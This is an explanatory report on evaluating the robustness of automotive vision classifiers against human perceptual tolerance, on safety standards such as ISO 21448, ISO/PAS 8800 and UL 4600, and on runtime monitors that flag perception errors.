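To make a list of image changes, Hu and colleagues started with a 1,470-entry version of the hazard checklist by Zendel and colleagues and kept the 954 entries that a single altered image can represent. They then looked through 50 image transformations from two software collections. Forty-five matched a hazard on the checklist, and 31 of those could vary smoothly in strength. They kept one transformation per checklist entry, which left eight. Defocus blur, for example, matches an entry about the camera's focus.

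The settings of different transformations are not comparable, and the same setting can have opposite effects, since brightening helps a dark picture but spoils a bright one. The team therefore measured the visible result, using two existing measures of image quality. Visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) estimates whether people can notice a change at all. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how good the altered picture is compared with the original, where 1 means equally good. The *visual change*, written Δv, is

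Δv = 0 if VSNR rates the change as invisible or VIF is above 1; otherwise Δv = 1 − VIF

In an example with artificial frost, Hu and colleagues show a barely altered picture with a Δv of 0.005, a frosty but recognisable one at 0.71 and an unrecognisable one at 0.96.

About 2,000 people recruited online then judged whether pictures contained a car. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, as in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. For ImageNet photographs, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images per transformation. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. This produced 80,000 answers. A smaller experiment used four transformations on the low-resolution pictures of CIFAR-10.

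The team sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point at which people began to do significantly worse, once for accuracy and once for how often people gave the same answer to both versions of a picture. The table shows most of the resulting limits.

| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same answer | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
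| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

By this measure, people tolerated far more blur than colour jitter, so an equal Δv does not mean equal difficulty. This matters little as long as each transformation has its own limit. The limits barely changed when the team recalculated them from random subsets of 60% of the images. But they differ between the two collections, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures like those from its own cameras.

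### Two requirements for the model

The limits become part of two requirements. *Correctness-preservation* concerns accuracy:

accuracy on altered images within the limit ≥ accuracy on the originals

*Prediction-preservation* concerns whether the model gives the same answer before and after the change:

share of answers kept within the limit ≥ share of answers kept under the faintest changes

Here "the faintest changes" are those in the 5% of image pairs with the lowest Δv. A model that keeps 99% of its answers under those changes must also keep 99% over the whole range of changes that people tolerate. This check needs no labels, so engineers can run it on ordinary road footage.

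Each requirement covers a weakness of the other. A model can keep the same accuracy while getting different pictures right before and after the change, and it can keep the same answers even if they are wrong. Neither requirement sets a minimum level of accuracy, so developers need a separate requirement for that. For example, a model that recognises only 60% of cars in both the original and the altered pictures still satisfies the first requirement.

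### What the tests found

Hu and colleagues tested how well 13 publicly available classifiers recognised cars. None met either requirement with 95% confidence, but these failures are less serious than they sound. Gaussian noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. With that much spread, a model must score about one point higher on altered images than on the originals to pass. ResNet-50 was right on 99.5% of the originals, so it would have failed even with a perfect score on the altered images.

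The size of the drop in accuracy is more informative than whether a model meets the requirement. For the models tested on ImageNet photographs, accuracy never fell by much more than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a model called RLAT fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes in contrast that people tolerate.

The existing benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, also ranked RLAT last for contrast, but it ranked RLAT first of seven for JPEG compression and so did not reveal the model's weakness there. Over the range of compression that people tolerate, RLAT came fifth. Its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 94.4%, which means it made nearly eight times as many errors. A related model, RLATAugMixNoJSD, came second for accuracy in both tests but last for keeping its answers the same. Hu and colleagues present this as a second failure that accuracy alone would not reveal.

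The published figures for these two models are inconsistent. The limit for JPEG compression on CIFAR-10 is 0.60 for both requirements. If RLAT's accuracy fell by 4.8 points over that range, at least 4.8% of its answers must have changed, but the paper's table implies that only 2.3% did. For the other model, the reported share of changed answers is too high for its accuracy. Swapping the two models' shares of changed answers would remove most of the conflict. It would also rank RLAT last at keeping its answers, which is closer to the paper's text, where RLAT is at the bottom for JPEG compression. But the second model would no longer be an example of high accuracy with unstable answers.

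The comparison of test ranges is firmer evidence. CIFAR-10-C and its counterpart ImageNet-C use five fixed strengths per transformation. ImageNet-C's strongest blur, noise and frost are weaker than people can tolerate, while its strongest brightness change is more than they can tolerate. Such a benchmark can therefore miss failures that would surprise people, and can also penalise a model for misclassifying pictures that people cannot recognise.

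Everything above concerns only whether a picture contains a car, but a detector also has to place a box around each object. *DecompoVision* (2023), by the same group, describes the original method as limited to simple tasks such as classification and extends it to object detection.

### Which changes to include

The method can catch a failure that people do not expect, as long as someone has included the right kind of change. The changes come from a checklist that experts wrote by imagining hazards. Hu and colleagues dropped the checklist's entries about time, because a single altered image cannot show a change over time. A flashing emergency light would therefore be hard to include, even though its effect on individual frames is easy to measure.

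*What to Check* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to select transformations by matching them with descriptions of hazardous situations. For example, it matches "frost on the windshield" with software that adds artificial frost. This makes engineers less likely to forget to test a hazard they have already described, but someone must still describe the hazard first. Nobody had described reflective strips as a hazard when the standard test mannequin's clothing was chosen.

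The principle could still apply to clothing. Drivers recognise a pedestrian with or without reflective strips, so a detector should too. But Δv was designed for degraded pictures, and strips change the scene itself. Testers would need matched pictures of the same person with and without the strips.

### Harmful changes that the metric rates as small

A single score for a whole picture is a poor measure of a small part of it. A pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 80 pixels tall covers less than 1% of an image from SMIRK's camera. Blur in that area alone could hide the pedestrian and barely change the score. The compression study by Dremin and colleagues is another reason not to use general measures of image quality to judge how hard an image is for a machine.

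Changes too faint to see get a Δv of zero, which puts them within the range that the model should withstand. The test rarely catches failures on adversarial examples, though, because it picks the strength of each transformation at random, and random changes almost never match the harmful direction of an adversarial example. Changes that improve the picture for people, such as a moderate increase in contrast, also get a Δv of zero, although they alter the pixel values that the model receives.

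Prediction-preservation has a more serious gap, because its target is the model's own behaviour under the faintest changes. Suppose a detector changes 10% of its answers as soon as the image changes at all, and no more after that. It keeps 90% of its answers both under the faintest changes and over the whole range, so it meets the target. None of the 13 models behaved like this. But in the haze and blur tests on person detectors, barely perceptible changes sometimes caused a catastrophic drop in performance, and such a detector might still meet this requirement. A fixed target, such as 99% of answers kept, would close the gap.

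Both requirements also average over many images and strengths, so testers would have to apply them to each group of images separately to find a blind spot.

### Where human vision is too low a standard

Drivers see poorly at night, and if people cannot recognise a pedestrian in a dark picture, the rule does not require the machine to recognise that pedestrian either. A car with radar or a heat-sensitive camera might still detect the person, and buyers of an automatic brake would expect it to help where they cannot see. In the IIHS tests, the Subaru Forester did well in conditions that are hard for drivers.

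Hu and colleagues rightly describe human tolerance as a minimum. That minimum is fairly low, because participants with more viewing time would probably have tolerated more. An assessor who needs a stricter standard for night driving has to base it on the danger instead, for example on the distance at which the car must detect a pedestrian to stop in time.

### What ISO 21448 asks of engineers

A car can fail to detect a person even when none of its parts is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers such hazards. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or components that do not perform well enough. BSI, the British standards body, distinguishes this from functional safety, which deals with system failures and is covered by the older ISO 26262 series.

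An insufficiency may do no harm until a triggering condition occurs. In the Mazda CX-5, the insufficiency lay somewhere between the sensors and the brakes, and reflective strips at night triggered it. One clause of the ISO standard covers how to identify insufficiencies and triggering conditions, including those for sensors. Engineers therefore have to name the conditions, much as they do in a HAZOP.

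A later clause of the standard covers the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report by the standards association ASAM, developers have to show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones.

Engineers can use test drives to estimate how often new kinds of hazard appear, without having to imagine each one beforehand. If a test fleet drives a million miles without meeting a new kind of hazard, and such hazards turn up at random, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three per million miles. The figure holds only for the roads, seasons and software version they tested, and only if they notice the hazards that occur. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, nothing unusual happens,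 and the engineers may never count the failure.

ISO also has a clause on the period after release, with topics to observe and a process for resolving any problems found. A triggering condition that nobody listed before release can therefore be added later, possibly after a crash.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, partly fills a gap left by ISO 21448, which is not specifically about machine learning. It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles and describes properties that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It focuses on machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks.

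ISO's August 2024 draft covers the derivation of safety requirements and the design of thresholds, architecture and data. Someone has to think of reflective clothing before they can write a requirement about it or check whether the training data lacks it. Architecture depends less on foresight, because a second type of sensor can catch some misses whatever their cause.

The document is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. ISO marked it "to be revised" in February 2026. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 was still current in June 2026.

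UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would not apply to the emergency brake in an ordinary car. It requires a *safety case*, which UL Standards & Engagement defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Koopman helped propose the standard. The third edition, from March 2023, added self-driving lorries and was still the latest in June 2026.

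The first edition already contained what UL called "extensive prompt lists". A prompt can remind a team of a hazard it would have forgotten, but only if the writers of the list thought of that hazard. For other hazards, the standard helps mainly by requiring developers to argue the whole case. A developer who claims that a car detects pedestrians has to offer evidence, and a reviewer can ask which pedestrians the evidence covers. The reviewer may learn that every test figure wore the same clothes, but only by thinking to ask about clothing.

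*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes listing every rare situation as "a daunting task". According to the paper, UL 4600 requires evidence but doesn't prescribe a technique. The rule based on human vision could supply some of that evidence, and Hu and colleagues hope to use their requirements in safety cases.

### Monitors that watch for errors on the road

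If testing misses an error, a *runtime monitor* may still catch it while the system is in use. The monitor checks the image, the model's internal values or its output, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. SMIRK's anomaly detector is an example. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) built a monitor for a small drone flying through a forest because they considered it impossible to anticipate every condition that might make its vision system fail. The monitor learned from earlier flights which images led to bad decisions.

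Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor on a detector that finds the runway for a landing aircraft:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for.
- A novelty monitor rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
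- A model monitor rejects detections whose internal values differ from those of correct detections in training.

They tested the detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. It made an error on about 20% of them, by a strict standard for how well the box had to fit. The percentages below follow from their results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | All images rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
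|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 21% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model | 20% | 11% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The detector had handled three-quarters of the rejected images correctly. Only the model monitor did clearly better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject this many good images are not ready for safety-critical use.

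When images were altered with the lowest level of Gaussian noise, the novelty monitor rejected almost all of them, including nearly all those that the detector got right. With a medium level of frosted blur, the novelty and model monitors together missed 71% of the errors. Both monitors can react to changes that people would not notice, but only if those changes affect what the monitors measure.

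A missed pedestrian is particularly hard to catch because the software that plans the car's path receives no sign that an object is missing (*TRIM*, October 2026). The paper tracks a lidar detector's internal values over several frames, which worked better than checking one frame at a time.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor specifically on missed people. It compares the internal values of the detector YOLOv8 with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and rejects the image if the two do not fit together. They set it to reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The table shows the share of people detected in the images that the monitor accepted.

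| Images | No monitor | New monitor | Three standard novelty monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.1% to 65.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 67.3% to 68.3% |
| Six unfamiliar kinds, average | 29.1% | 34.2% | 29.8% to 32.8% |

The standard novelty monitors hardly helped on ordinary photographs, because the detector often misses people in pictures that are not unusual. Most invisible causes also leave the scene looking ordinary. Training a monitor on the detector's actual misses helped much more, but the detector still missed about one person in six in the photographs that this monitor accepted, and more than one in four in bad weather. The six unfamiliar kinds of image include cartoons, sketches and tattoos as well as bad weather, so their average is a poor guide to performance on roads. The monitor also has to run a second large network, and Zimmermann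 and colleagues did not measure the delay this adds.

Monitors can also compare the outputs of different parts of a driving system, such as the obstacles found by the camera and by lidar. Antonante and colleagues tried this in a simulator with Baidu's driving software. Their monitors typically needed less than five milliseconds, and in realistic scenarios gave enough notice to stop before an accident. The monitors depend on at least one part of the system being right.

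An alarm also helps only if the system can then do something safe. When the drone's monitor predicted a failure, the drone moved sideways for about three seconds to get a better view. SMIRK has no such option. When its anomaly detector rejects an image, the car does not brake, so the detector can itself cause misses, as it did with the construction worker. Braking at every alarm would prevent those misses, but the car would stop for no reason whenever the detector was wrong.
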